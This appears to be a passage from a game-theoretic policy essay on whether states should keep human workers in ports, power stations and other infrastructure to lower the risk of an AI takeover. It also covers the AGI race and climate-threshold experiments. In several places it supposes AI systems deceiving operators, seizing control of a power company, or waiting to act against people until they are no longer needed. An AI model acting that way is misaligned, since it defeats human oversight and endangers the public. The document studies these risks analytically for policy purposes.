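Under the best-shot rule, a state that automates adds nothing to the risk as long as another state keeps its human posts. Only the last state with human posts would face a harm of 4 for a gain of 2 if it automated. So nine states automate and one refrains. The nine get about 1.1 each, while the one that refrains loses business to all of them and gets −1. This is a game of chicken with ten equilibria, one for each state that could be the one to refrain.

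Identical states have no obvious way to decide which of them should refrain from automating. Arce and Sandler call this the "curse of symmetry", a term from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Each state could choose at random, but this is dangerous. States will only do so if automating and refraining look equally good, which in the example requires a 50% chance that all nine others automate. Each state then automates with a probability of about 93%, and the probability that all ten do is 46%. With only two states, the probability that both automate would be 25%.

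A treaty that made everyone refrain would avoid the danger, but it would be wasteful. All ten states would get 0, whereas they would each get 0.9 if one state kept its posts and each of the others paid it about 0.21. A sensible treaty would therefore choose one state to keep its posts, or a few in case one failed, and make the others compensate it.

The best argument for this rule is that AI depends on a worldwide supply chain. If only one country makes an essential part, the people who run its factory protect the whole world. Forethought's example is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print circuits on chips. Forethought asks readers to imagine the United States having to rediscover all of ASML's progress before it could make more chips.

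But a bottleneck may only be temporary. Forethought supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third in the short term, and thinks that a leading country could reduce the loss by decoupling gradually. AI systems could try the same while their existing chips lasted. When Cotra and Lee discussed how hard it would be to automate every supplier, their moderator, Collier, noted that companies have less incentive to automate the many steps far upstream from chips, such as mining ores. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of these tasks, so a company would not need to design a special machine for each.

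Most countries also get no such power from the supply chain. Dutch engineers may be hard to replace, but a country that imports all its chips and machinery can't protect anyone else by keeping people in its ports. If the best-shot rule applies at all, the game of chicken is between the few countries that hold an essential link. If two countries can make the same part, both have to keep people in the work, since AI systems could get the part from whichever country had automated.

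A human-run country might also serve as a refuge from which people could resist a takeover or rebuild after one, but this seems less promising. In the ten-state example, the refuge would face nine automated economies with nine times its initial output, and the gap would widen if Forethought is right about growth. The refuge would also need to make its own spare parts or depend on imports from AI-controlled places. Even a successful refuge might not help people elsewhere very much. Humanity would survive, which matters enormously, but the governments of the other nine states would still have lost their countries.

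Cautious governments would behave differently depending on the rule. DeCanio and Fremstad consider players who choose the option with the least bad worst case, without guessing what others will do. Under the best-shot rule, a state that keeps its posts gets −1 at worst, and one that automates may get −3, so cautious states keep their posts. Under the weakest-link rule, a state that keeps its posts may get −5, because it can both lose business and suffer the takeover risk, while one that automates gets −3 at worst. Caution then leads all ten states to automate, although none of them wanted to go first.

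### Rules in between

Arce and Sandler think that pure weakest-link and best-shot rules are uncommon in international problems and that milder versions fit better. Under a "weaker-link" rule, the smallest contribution matters most, the next smallest somewhat less, and so on. Under a "better-shot" rule, the largest contribution matters most, but smaller ones still help.

The earlier test also applies to these cases. At H = 4, the game is an assurance game if the first state to automate adds more than half of the full risk and the later ones share the rest. If the first state would add 60%, automating would do it 2.4 of harm, so it refrains. If it would add 40%, the harm would be only 1.6, and the game is a prisoners' dilemma. The game is chicken if the last state to automate adds more than half.

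So it isn't enough to know that the first automated country would be the most dangerous. Arce and Sandler give an example in which a similar distinction matters. Two players can each contribute up to two units to a shared good, at a cost of 2 per unit, and in both versions the smaller contribution counts for more. When extra contributions keep most of their value, it is an equilibrium for both players to contribute fully. When their value falls off faster, one player contributes a single unit and the other free-rides. The contributor then gets 1 and the free-rider gets 3, although both would get 4 by contributing fully.

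At H = 4, an assurance game always needs all ten states to refrain, because only one of the ten steps can add more than half of the risk. A larger H can make restraint sturdier. At H = 12, a step deters a state if it adds more than a sixth of the full risk. Suppose each of the first four states to automate adds a fifth, and the other six add the rest between them. A state will then keep its posts as long as no more than three others have automated. DeCanio and Fremstad describe a similar threshold in climate negotiations, a critical mass beyond which the remaining countries want to join in. Such a threshold helps only if governments know roughly where it is.

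In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer tested these rules in laboratory experiments in which players moved one after another. The results strongly supported the theory's prediction that free-riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. However, the players were not governments, and they knew which rule they were playing under.

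### When there is no dilemma

A treaty has nothing to do if the danger is small enough, and in some circumstances it has nothing to do if the danger is large enough. With ten states and g and r both equal to 1, the games change with H as follows:

| Expected harm (H) | Equal steps | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | All automate, and rightly | All automate, and rightly | All automate, though one refuge may be worth paying for |
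| 1 to 2 | Prisoners' dilemma | Prisoners' dilemma | Prisoners' dilemma |
| 2 to 20 | Prisoners' dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
| Above 20 | Each state refrains alone | Assurance game | Chicken |

If H is below g, limits aren't worth having, with a partial exception under the best-shot rule. At H = 0.5, full automation gives each of the ten states 0.5. Under that rule, if one state kept its posts, it would lose 1.5, but the other nine would gain 5.5 in total. They could compensate it for its loss and still have 4 to share.

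When risk grows in equal steps and H is above 20, a state that automated would lose more from its own tenth of the risk than the 2 it would gain, so it keeps its posts even if all the others automate. DeCanio and Fremstad suggest that something like this may explain the success of the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. The damage may have looked so serious to countries such as the United States that they wanted to cut these chemicals whatever others did.

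No amount of fear has this effect under the weakest-link rule. Once another state has automated, keeping one's own posts no longer reduces the risk, so the size of H doesn't matter. The same is true under the best-shot rule as long as another state keeps its posts.

DeCanio and Fremstad's main argument about climate change is that governments that took the risk of catastrophe seriously enough would be in an assurance game, not a prisoners' dilemma. That would be wrong if risk grew in equal steps. As H rose, states would stay in a prisoners' dilemma until each preferred to refrain even if no other did, without passing through an assurance game. The argument works because they also believe that any one major economy that keeps polluting endangers everyone, which is close to the weakest-link rule. To make the same argument about automation, one would have to show both that a takeover would be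 terrible and that a single automated country endangers all the others.

### How rivalry changes the game

Rivalry produces the row of prisoners' dilemmas in the table, where H lies between 1 and 2. A single state can't add more than the full risk, so its own automation can never harm it by more than H. If H is smaller than g + r, every state automates, whatever the rule. If H is also larger than g, they all end up worse off than if none had. A larger r widens this range of H. In the example, H = 4 gives an assurance game under the weakest-link rule when r = 1, because the first state to automate would get −2. If r were 3.5, it would get 0.5 and so would automate. The same change would turn chicken into a prisoners' dilemma, since even the last state would then automate.

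Without rivalry (r = 0), the range would disappear, and states under the weakest-link rule would be in an assurance game whenever limits were worth having. Water and household electricity are close to this case, and chips are the furthest from it. When risk grows in equal steps, removing rivalry helps much less, because each state would still gain 1 by automating and harm itself by only 0.4.

Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states are more likely to cooperate when they gain little by exploiting others and lose little by being exploited. That explains why rivalry is so damaging. Here r determines both the gain and the loss, since it is also what a state loses if it alone keeps its posts. Jervis adds that a state that can withstand being cheated can wait to see what others do instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign. A country could wait for proof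 that its neighbour had automated its waterworks, but it might not dare to wait if the neighbour seemed to be automating its chip plants.

The security dilemma in Jervis's title is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Automation can have this effect. A government may automate its power stations only because it fears strikes or a wartime shortage of engineers, but its rivals will see an economy that can outlast theirs.

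Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did. If both built, Britain would have spent a lot of money for no advantage, but if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off, so the memo recommended building. As Jervis notes, it never mentioned the possibility of neither side building. An official who thinks only about r could easily make the same omission about ports. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) also emphasizes rivalry, and expects a prisoners' dilemma over advanced AI for as long as each side believes it can race and win.

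### How many games are possible

Two players who each have two options and rank the four outcomes without ties can be in 144 different games. DeCanio and Fremstad went through all of them and kept those that could describe climate negotiations. They required that both players prefer joint restraint to joint pollution, and that each player's pollution hurt the other. That left 25:

- eight in which both countries cut their pollution without any real conflict;
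- the prisoners' dilemma and two close relatives;
- one assurance game;
- chicken and four relatives;
- six "unhappy" games, in which one country cuts its pollution and the other doesn't;
- two in which at least one country always wants to change its choice, so no pair of choices is stable.

The same requirements suit automation. The payoff function meets the first whenever H is larger than g, and the second because every state that automates takes business from the others. But only five of the 25 games are symmetric: the prisoners' dilemma, the assurance game, chicken and two of the games without conflict. An analysis that assumes identical states therefore leaves out the other twenty.

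A difference in size is enough to produce one of them. Suppose there are only two states, still with g = 1, r = 1 and H = 4. Automation by the larger state would add 60% of the full risk, and automation by the smaller would add 40%. The larger state would gain 2 by automating but suffer 2.4 of harm from the added risk, so it keeps its posts whatever the smaller does. The smaller state would also gain 2 but suffer only 1.6 of added harm, so it always automates. The larger state ends up with −2.6 and the smaller with 0.4.

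This is one of DeCanio and Fremstad's unhappy games. Promises and reassurance won't help, because the larger state is already restraining itself and the smaller one gains by automating however much it trusts its neighbour. But the larger state would be 2.6 better off if the smaller refrained, and the smaller would give up only 0.4, so a payment from the larger state could easily leave both better off. A threat might also work if the larger state could make it believable.

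## Disagreement about the payoffs and trust between states

So far we have assumed that the ten states agree about how much harm automation would do. Real governments disagree, and each acts on what it believes the payoffs are, even when it is wrong, and on what it thinks the others believe. Nobody seems to have analyzed this for infrastructure, but several people have argued about whether the race to build advanced AI is a prisoners' dilemma, and much of that argument is about beliefs.

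### Is the race to build AI a prisoners' dilemma?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond to the argument that the United States must build artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) before China does. For the sake of argument, they accept its premises that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, that states know this, and that states care most about their own survival.

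Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is very dangerous if those premises are true. If China thought an American project would make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. An AI that could defeat the world's armies would be a catastrophe for its makers if they lost control of it, and it would probably have improved too fast for them to learn much about controlling it. Even if they kept control, a few people would hold enough power to end American democracy. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody built it, and would build it only if it expected the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game.

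In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their payoff table fits their description only if the column player's number comes first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will, so holding back requires very little trust. But in another of their examples, the United States puts the risk of losing control at 10% and the chance that China would build superintelligence first at 20%, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. The United States therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too.

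Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the think tank RAND, find that the race could be either game. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can substitute for people on most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster, less careful one. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets a smaller amount, B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer a cost c. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected reward by

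(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

If the gain from accelerating is more than c, the race is a prisoners' dilemma, but if it is less, the countries can also settle on the normal pace. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2, so c has to be more than 2 for the countries to be able to settle on the normal pace.

A simpler argument against modelling the race as a prisoners' dilemma uses the probability that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. Suppose winning the race has a payoff of 1 and catastrophe has a payoff of -9. If that probability is above 10%, a state that expects its rival to hold back will prefer to hold back too. If the payoff from catastrophe is -99, the threshold is 1%. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a state can't lose to a rival that isn't racing.

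The harm a state expects from losing does affect how much trust it needs, though. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 20% and each state has an even chance of winning if both build. If the harm from losing is 1, a state should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If the harm is 5, the threshold rises to 71%. People who worry about China winning therefore have good reason to want more assurance, but they are wrong to conclude that the race must be a prisoners' dilemma.

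*Why AGI is not like climate change* is more pessimistic because governments may not understand the payoffs. Leaders who believe in a prize for winning have a reason to race even if the prize isn't real. With overfishing, states eventually correct such beliefs because everyone can see the catch shrinking. False beliefs about AI are harder to correct because a lead doesn't shrink with use, rivals can't easily see each other's failures to control their AI, and there may be only one round. But the essay accepts that a state that races and loses control hasn't won anything. If both sides came to believe that racing was likely to end in loss of control, the game would move towards an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman largely avoid this problem by assuming that states are well informed.

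A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), begins with a prisoners' dilemma between the United States and China. In this model, cooperation would give both the highest economic growth, but the dominant outcome is for each to sabotage the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation begin to appear only when Root adds cumulative risks, such as AI with the wrong goals. Abraham and colleagues are more hopeful about repetition, which they find can help if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and going slowly brings greater benefits than racing until it does.

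The threat of sabotage might also prevent a race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, much as nuclear powers deter attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, replies that this threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons.

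### What carries over to infrastructure

Abraham and colleagues' test is almost the same as the test for automation under the weakest-link rule, with their gain from accelerating alone in place of g + r and their c in place of H. The substitution works because they assume that a second accelerating country adds no danger beyond the first. They list this assumption among the model's limitations and note that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

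The assumption is reasonable for superintelligence, which somebody only has to build once, but less reasonable for automating ports and power stations. If the risk grows in equal steps, automation remains a prisoners' dilemma at H = 4, even if the AI race is an assurance game.

Military advantage is even less relevant to infrastructure, because a country can't disarm its rivals by automating its own ports. Losing a race to automate would therefore be less frightening, which keeps r down. But Katzke and Futerman's case for restraint also depends on the dangers of a pre-emptive war and a coup, and automated waterworks are unlikely to cause either. That would leave fear of AI takeover as nearly the only reason for restraint.

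Automation also pays immediately, while the gains in the basic AGI race come at the end. In the repeated version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let countries earn something in each round before AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and countries keep the pace they first chose, restraint holds only if c exceeds the gain from accelerating alone by more than nine times the extra profit per round. Similarly, a port that saves money every year by automating won't be much deterred by a takeover that might happen in ten years.

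On the other hand, governments automate infrastructure gradually and can reverse it as long as they can still find the workers. They would therefore have more chances to notice a mistake than in a single-round race.

Katzke and Futerman expect that states could check a ban on superintelligence because a project to build it would look different from ordinary AI and the economy wouldn't yet depend on it. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because it meets neither condition. Automated infrastructure is closer to AI in general. Inspectors would have to look inside systems that a country depends on, and might learn how to disable them. Sabotage is also a worse option for infrastructure, because an attack that shut down a rival's automated grid would also shut down its hospitals.

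### One sceptic among ten

Suppose nine of the ten states still put H at 4, but the tenth thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely and puts it at 0.4. Under the weakest-link rule, the sceptic gains 2 by automating and expects to lose only 0.4, so it automates whatever the others do. The other nine then follow, and by their own estimates they end up with −3 each. The sceptic thinks it gets 0.6, which is better than the 0 it would have had under the treaty.

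This makes the sceptic harder to deal with than a state that is only a little less worried than the others. Thinking one step ahead might stop a state with H = 1.5 from starting, since it would lose 0.5 once everyone had followed, but it doesn't stop the sceptic.

The other nine states could pay the one that doubts the danger not to automate. It would want at least 1.6 to give up being the only state that automates. That is about 0.18 from each of the nine, much less than the 3 that each would otherwise lose. The payment might be hard to defend at home, since voters would be paying a foreign government to protect itself from a danger it doesn't believe in.

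A sceptic matters less under the other two rules. If the risk grows in equal steps, all ten states automate anyway at H = 4. Under the best-shot rule, a sceptic could even help, because the others know it won't be the one to keep its posts, which leaves nine candidates.

### How much trust restraint needs

Even without a sceptic, states in an assurance game have to trust each other. Under the weakest-link rule, a state that keeps its posts does 2 better than if it automated when all nine others keep theirs, and 2 worse when even one doesn't. So a state should expect to gain from keeping its posts only if the chance that all nine others keep theirs is more than one half. In general, that chance has to exceed (g + r)/H.

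That condition is hard to meet when there are nine other states. If their choices are independent, each has to be about 93% likely to refrain, because 0.93 to the ninth power is roughly a half. If a state thought that each of the others had a 10% chance of being a secret sceptic, it would put the chance that none of them was at only 39%. It would therefore automate, even though it would expect about eight of the nine to agree with it about the danger.

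More states make this harder and more fear makes it easier:

| Number of states | Trust needed in each other state at H = 4 | At H = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 71% | 32% |
| 10 | 93% | 77% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 98% |

Removing rivalry also helps. With r = 0 and H = 4, ten states need to trust each other at about 86%.

In game theory, risk dominance describes which equilibrium is safer when players are unsure of each other. In a game between two identical players, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, holding back is risk-dominant because a state needs only an 11% chance that the other will hold back to make doing the same worthwhile. In the automation example with two states, the required chance is exactly 50%, so neither equilibrium is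 risk-dominant.

With ten states, the same test strongly favours automation. If each of the other nine is equally likely to keep its posts or automate, the chance that all nine keep them is 1 in 512, and the tenth state would keep its own only if H were above 1,024. All ten would be better off if none automated, but a government that knew nothing about the others' intentions would automate.

The states' choices may not be independent. If all ten governments had just watched the same frightening accident, one keeping its posts would be good evidence that the rest would too. The chance that all nine others kept theirs could then be above a half, even if each was only 80% likely to. A public signing ceremony might have a similar effect, since each government would see the others commit.

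Two states can't establish trust just by showing each other that they are rational, as Katzke and Futerman suggest they could. In an assurance game it is rational to automate if one expects others to, so each state also needs to know what the others expect. Katzke and Futerman are more convincing when they say that inspections need not be perfect, though judging by the table, inspections would have to be very good if a hundred states were involved.

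### What governments and the public say

Statements from the United States have varied widely. On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump called the fear that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax and compared it to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that slowing down would waste America's lead over China. Taken literally, these statements imply an H close to zero and a large r.

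Less than two weeks later, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). But Trump also told leaders there that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Washington had also tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

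The agreement closest to an automation limit concerns weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, and that competition over AI wouldn't affect this (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement may also fit Barrett's suspicion that states promise what they would have done anyway, since few leaders want a machine to start a war.

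China's government talks more consistently about losing control of AI. In a July speech, Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI always under human control, and for a global framework based on consensus (Xi, *Full text*, 2026). Xi also warned against stretching the idea of national security too far. In September, a foreign ministry spokesperson called for stronger safeguards to stop AI getting out of control (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). The day before, the same spokesperson had criticised "fear-mongering" after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for AI companies to slow down (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026).

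None of this commits China to keeping people in power stations. Human control could mean a supervisor who can stop a machine, and such a supervisor doesn't hold a human post. In the same July speech, Xi praised China's "intelligent manufacturing" and described AI's move into the physical world as part of a historic opportunity. A government could sincerely fear losing control of AI and still see no reason to limit automation at its ports.

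The American public is more worried than its president sounded in September. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% that it was advancing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, reported by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This gives American politicians some reason to support limits. However, H depends on whether human posts would make a takeover less likely, and neither pollster asked about that. Someone who fears AI could still think that keeping crane drivers wouldn't help.

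### Could evidence change their minds?

A treaty can work even if governments disagree about the danger. Under the weakest-link rule, each government only has to estimate H to be above g + r, which is 2 in the example. Suppose every state accepts that, if AI is dangerous, full automation would cause each of them 40 in expected harm. A worried state that thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous would estimate H at 4, while a sceptical state that thinks the chance is 1% would estimate it at 0.4.

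Suppose an event occurs that is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic's estimate rises to about 9% and its H to 3.7, while the worried state's estimate rises to 53% and its H to 21. They disagree more than before in absolute terms, but the sceptic now prefers restraint if it trusts the others to refrain. Evidence five or six times as likely if AI is dangerous would have been just enough to change the sceptic's preference.

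Such evidence may be hard to find. An AI system that deceived its operators would show that AI can be dangerous, but not that keeping people in infrastructure jobs helps. An AI that tried to take control of a power company and failed because its engineers refused to cooperate would be much better evidence for this treaty. Years of automated ports running without trouble would be only weak evidence of safety if AI systems had reason not to act against people until they no longer needed them.

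Governments may also interpret the same evidence differently. A sceptical government that blamed an accident on one company's poor engineering might hardly change its estimate of H. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that interpretations may differ and leave this for future work.

Changing one government's mind in private isn't enough either. *Why AGI is not like climate change* emphasizes common knowledge, which means that each side knows the evidence, knows that the other knows it, and so on. If the sceptic quietly changed its mind but its president kept calling the danger a hoax, the other nine would still expect it to automate, so they would automate too. The new channel between the United States and China could help if it led them to examine incidents together, since each would see how seriously the other took them.

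### Why states might misstate their beliefs

A worried state could pretend to be a sceptic. If the other nine states were willing to pay a real sceptic 1.6 to keep its posts, a state with H = 4 could demand the same payment, even though it would willingly keep its posts without one. Larger payments would make more states appear to be sceptics.

States could also exaggerate the danger to slow down their rivals, and people already suspect each other of similar exaggeration. Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, describes the alarm about AI as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". If a government assumes that every warning has a hidden motive, it will learn very little from a sincere one. Warnings are more believable when they could harm the interests of whoever gives them, as when a company asks for rules that would restrict its own products, though even then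 it might hope the rules would hurt its competitors more.

Promises of restraint raise a similar problem. In the example, a state that has already decided to automate gets −2 if the other nine keep their posts and −3 if they all automate. It therefore wants the others to keep their posts, and will promise to keep its own even though it doesn't intend to. An honest state would make the same promise, so the others can't use it to distinguish honest states from dishonest ones.

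Rivalry accounts for the whole difference between −2 and −3. When r is zero, a state that automates gets −3 in both cases, so it has nothing to gain by lying. Promises about waterworks and household electricity should therefore be easier to believe than promises about chip plants. Even before a treaty, a government could keep people in waterworks that it could have automated. It would give up savings of 1, which a state that put H at 0.4 would have no reason to do.

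## When the point of danger is unknown

Governments could all fear an AI takeover without knowing how much automation would make one possible. In a 2013 paper on climate treaties, Barrett examined whether fear of a catastrophe can make countries comply without an enforcer. He concluded that it can if they know the exact threshold for the catastrophe, but that it usually can't if they don't.

### A sudden loss in the pollution model

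In the basic pollution model, a country's net benefit is wQ − cqᵢ²/2: its gain from all countries' cuts, Q, minus the cost of its own, qᵢ. Barrett adds a threshold, T. If total cuts fall short of it, every country loses a further X:

- wQ − cqᵢ²/2 if Q is at least T
- wQ − cqᵢ²/2 − X if Q is less than T

wQ is the benefit of slowing gradual climate change, and X is the damage from an abrupt change, such as the loss of the polar ice sheets.

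His example has 20 countries, with w and c both equal to 1 and a threshold T of 600. If the countries acted together but ignored the threshold, each would cut 20 units and get 200, minus the loss X from the catastrophe. To reach the threshold, each has to cut 30 units and gets 150. Each country therefore gives up 50 to avoid the catastrophe, which isn't worthwhile if X is less than 50.

Suppose a country acts only in its own interest. If the other 19 each cut 30 and it cuts only 1, the amount that would suit it best if there were no threshold, it saves 449.5 in costs and gives up 29 in benefits. It gains 420.5, but it also causes the catastrophe. If X is 420.5 or more, no country wants to do less than its share, and the countries are in something like an assurance game. There is still a bad equilibrium, in which every country cuts 1 because none can reach 600 alone. But all of them prefer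 the equilibrium in which each cuts 30, and a treaty is an easy way to settle on it.

Barrett shows that in this case a treaty with all 20 countries enforces itself. If one country leaves, the others can cut slightly less and leave it to make up the difference. It will do so to save itself. At X = 500, for example, a country outside the treaty would be willing to cut up to about 32.6 units, compared with 30 as a member.

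For losses between 50 and 420.5, the countries are in a prisoners' dilemma, and in this example no self-enforcing treaty gets them to safety.

### Why doubt about the threshold is worse than doubt about the damage

Suppose the countries know that T is 600 but think X is equally likely to be 0 or 1,000. If they care only about the average outcome, they will behave as if X were 500, and the treaty will still work, because falling even one unit short of T exposes them to the whole gamble, which is bad enough to deter them.

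Suppose the countries know X but think T could be anywhere between 590 and 610. To be safe, they have to cut 610 in total, or 30.5 each. A country that cuts one unit less saves about 30.5 in costs and loses 1 in benefits, but it raises the chance of catastrophe by only one twentieth. That risk deters it only if X is at least about 590. If T could be anywhere between 450 and 750, one unit changes the chance of catastrophe much less, and X has to be at least about 10,950. Barrett's table has 8,703 and 13,323 for these two cases. His payoff function doesn't seem to require losses that large, but on either set of figures the wide range makes coordination very hard. If the countries could act as one, they would want to rule out the catastrophe even if X were only 55 in the first case and about 260 in the second.

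Uncertainty about the threshold can therefore lead countries to do less, even as it makes them collectively want to do more. Barrett finds that this uncertainty normally turns the coordination problem back into a prisoners' dilemma.

One objection comes from the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued that if some climate outcomes are bad enough, the expected gain from cutting emissions is infinite. Barrett points out that, on Weitzman's assumptions, no treaty would be necessary, because each country would do everything it could regardless of the others. Barrett rules this out by assuming that countries don't put an unlimited value on survival. A government that thought AI takeover meant human extinction might reject that assumption. But it would then have to keep people in its infrastructure posts however expensive that became, and governments don't usually treat other small risks of extinction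 that way.

### Ten states and a hidden line

Barrett's reasoning also applies to the ten-state example, although this application is new. Suppose there is no added risk of takeover until four states have automated, and then the full risk arrives at once. If everyone knows this threshold, three states can automate safely. A fourth would gain 2 but suffer 4 of harm, so the remaining seven states refrain.

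All ten states would like to be among the three that automate, so a treaty would have to share out the places or compensate the states that missed out. In a second equilibrium, all ten automate, because once four have done so, another state's restraint doesn't help. But the states that keep their posts have good reason to keep the number at three, since they lose only a third of a point each, while full automation would leave every state with −3.

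If the number of automated states that triggers the danger is equally likely to be anything from one to ten, each state that automates adds a tenth of the full risk. The prisoners' dilemma of the equal-steps case returns, even though the real danger is a sudden jump.

It takes much less doubt than that to undo the result:

| Adjacent numbers at which the jump might come | Most harm a state can do itself by automating | Does it automate? |
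|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Not if it would trigger the jump |
| 2 | 2 | It is indifferent |
| 3 | 1.33 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.4 | Yes |

So if the ten states know that the jump will come when the fourth, fifth or sixth state automates, but not which, all ten will automate. In general, for restraint to survive, the number of equally likely possibilities has to be smaller than H/(g + r), which is 2 in the example. If the danger is greater, with H = 12, restraint survives with up to five possibilities. Without rivalry, as in water supply, it survives with up to three even when H = 4.

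Uncertainty about H does not cause this problem. If all ten states thought that H was equally likely to be 0 or 8, they would act as they do at H = 4. But they must share the estimate, because a lone sceptic would still automate.

The table also assumes that states learn nothing as they go. If the jump could come with the fourth, fifth or sixth state, and the fourth automated safely, the others would know that only two possibilities remained. If the fifth also automated safely, the sixth would know that its own automation would trigger the jump, and would hold back. But states can learn this way only if the danger appears promptly, and AI systems might wait before acting.

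Diekert (2015), in *Threatening Thresholds?*, is more hopeful about hidden thresholds. In his model, people share a resource that collapses if they use too much of it in any one period. They know their starting level of use is safe, and the higher that level is, the less they experiment with going beyond it. Even players who each pursue their own interest can coordinate on this. Today's level of automation might serve as a similar starting point, since it hasn't led to a takeover, and a freeze at that level would at least be easy to describe. But if the jump is equally likely to come at any of ten numbers, the first state to break the freeze still risks only 0.4 to gain 2.

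### Four hundred students and a spinning wheel

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play Barrett's game for money in 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05, which represented the benefit of slowing gradual climate change. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost about €15. The instructions didn't mention climate.

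Before contributing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, and everyone saw these numbers. Neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding. Ten groups played each of four versions of the game. The threshold was either 150 chips or an unknown number between 100 and 200, and the loss was either €15 or an unknown amount between €10 and €20. A computerised spinning wheel chose the unknown values at the end.

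With a known threshold of 150 chips, 18 of the 20 groups avoided catastrophe. Eight of the ten groups that knew the size of the loss succeeded, as did all ten that didn't, so uncertainty about the loss made no significant difference. With an unknown threshold, none of the 20 groups avoided catastrophe. Sixteen contributed too little to have any chance. The other four reduced the probability of catastrophe to between 80 and 93%, but lost on the spin of the wheel. Groups that knew the loss would be €15 contributed an average of 150.9 chips per group with the known threshold and 77.2 with the unknown one.

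The reason is that an expensive chip cost its buyer €1 but returned at most €0.20 when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. One more chip reduced the chance of losing €15 by at most one percentage point, which is worth €0.15, and earned its buyer another €0.05. Yet if the group had contributed all 200 chips, each member would have ended up €14 better off than if no one had contributed.

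The students seem to have understood this. Groups with an unknown threshold proposed higher targets than the others, around 166 chips on average, and then contributed less than half of that. They said in a questionnaire that they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute. When the threshold was known, 98% gave at least as much as they had pledged, compared with 18% when the threshold was unknown and the loss was known.

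An unknown threshold may still be better than none. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) ran a version of the game with no catastrophe, and groups contributed 49 chips on average. Fear of a catastrophe at an unknown point raised this to 77, but the extra chips gave almost no protection against it. Similarly, a vague fear of takeover could persuade states in an automation treaty to keep some posts they would otherwise have automated, but too few to prevent a takeover.

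### How much doubt is too much

An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 it earns back, so in theory a student should buy one only if it reduces the expected loss by at least €0.95. With a loss of €15, this puts a sharp cutoff at 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips, and a student should buy only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than that. The rule has the same form as H/(g + r) in the ten-state example, which is the harm divided by the gain from shirking.

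Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested it with three more ranges and 300 more students, and compared them with two of the earlier versions:

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Mean group contribution | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
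| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 154 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 117 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 113 | 46% |
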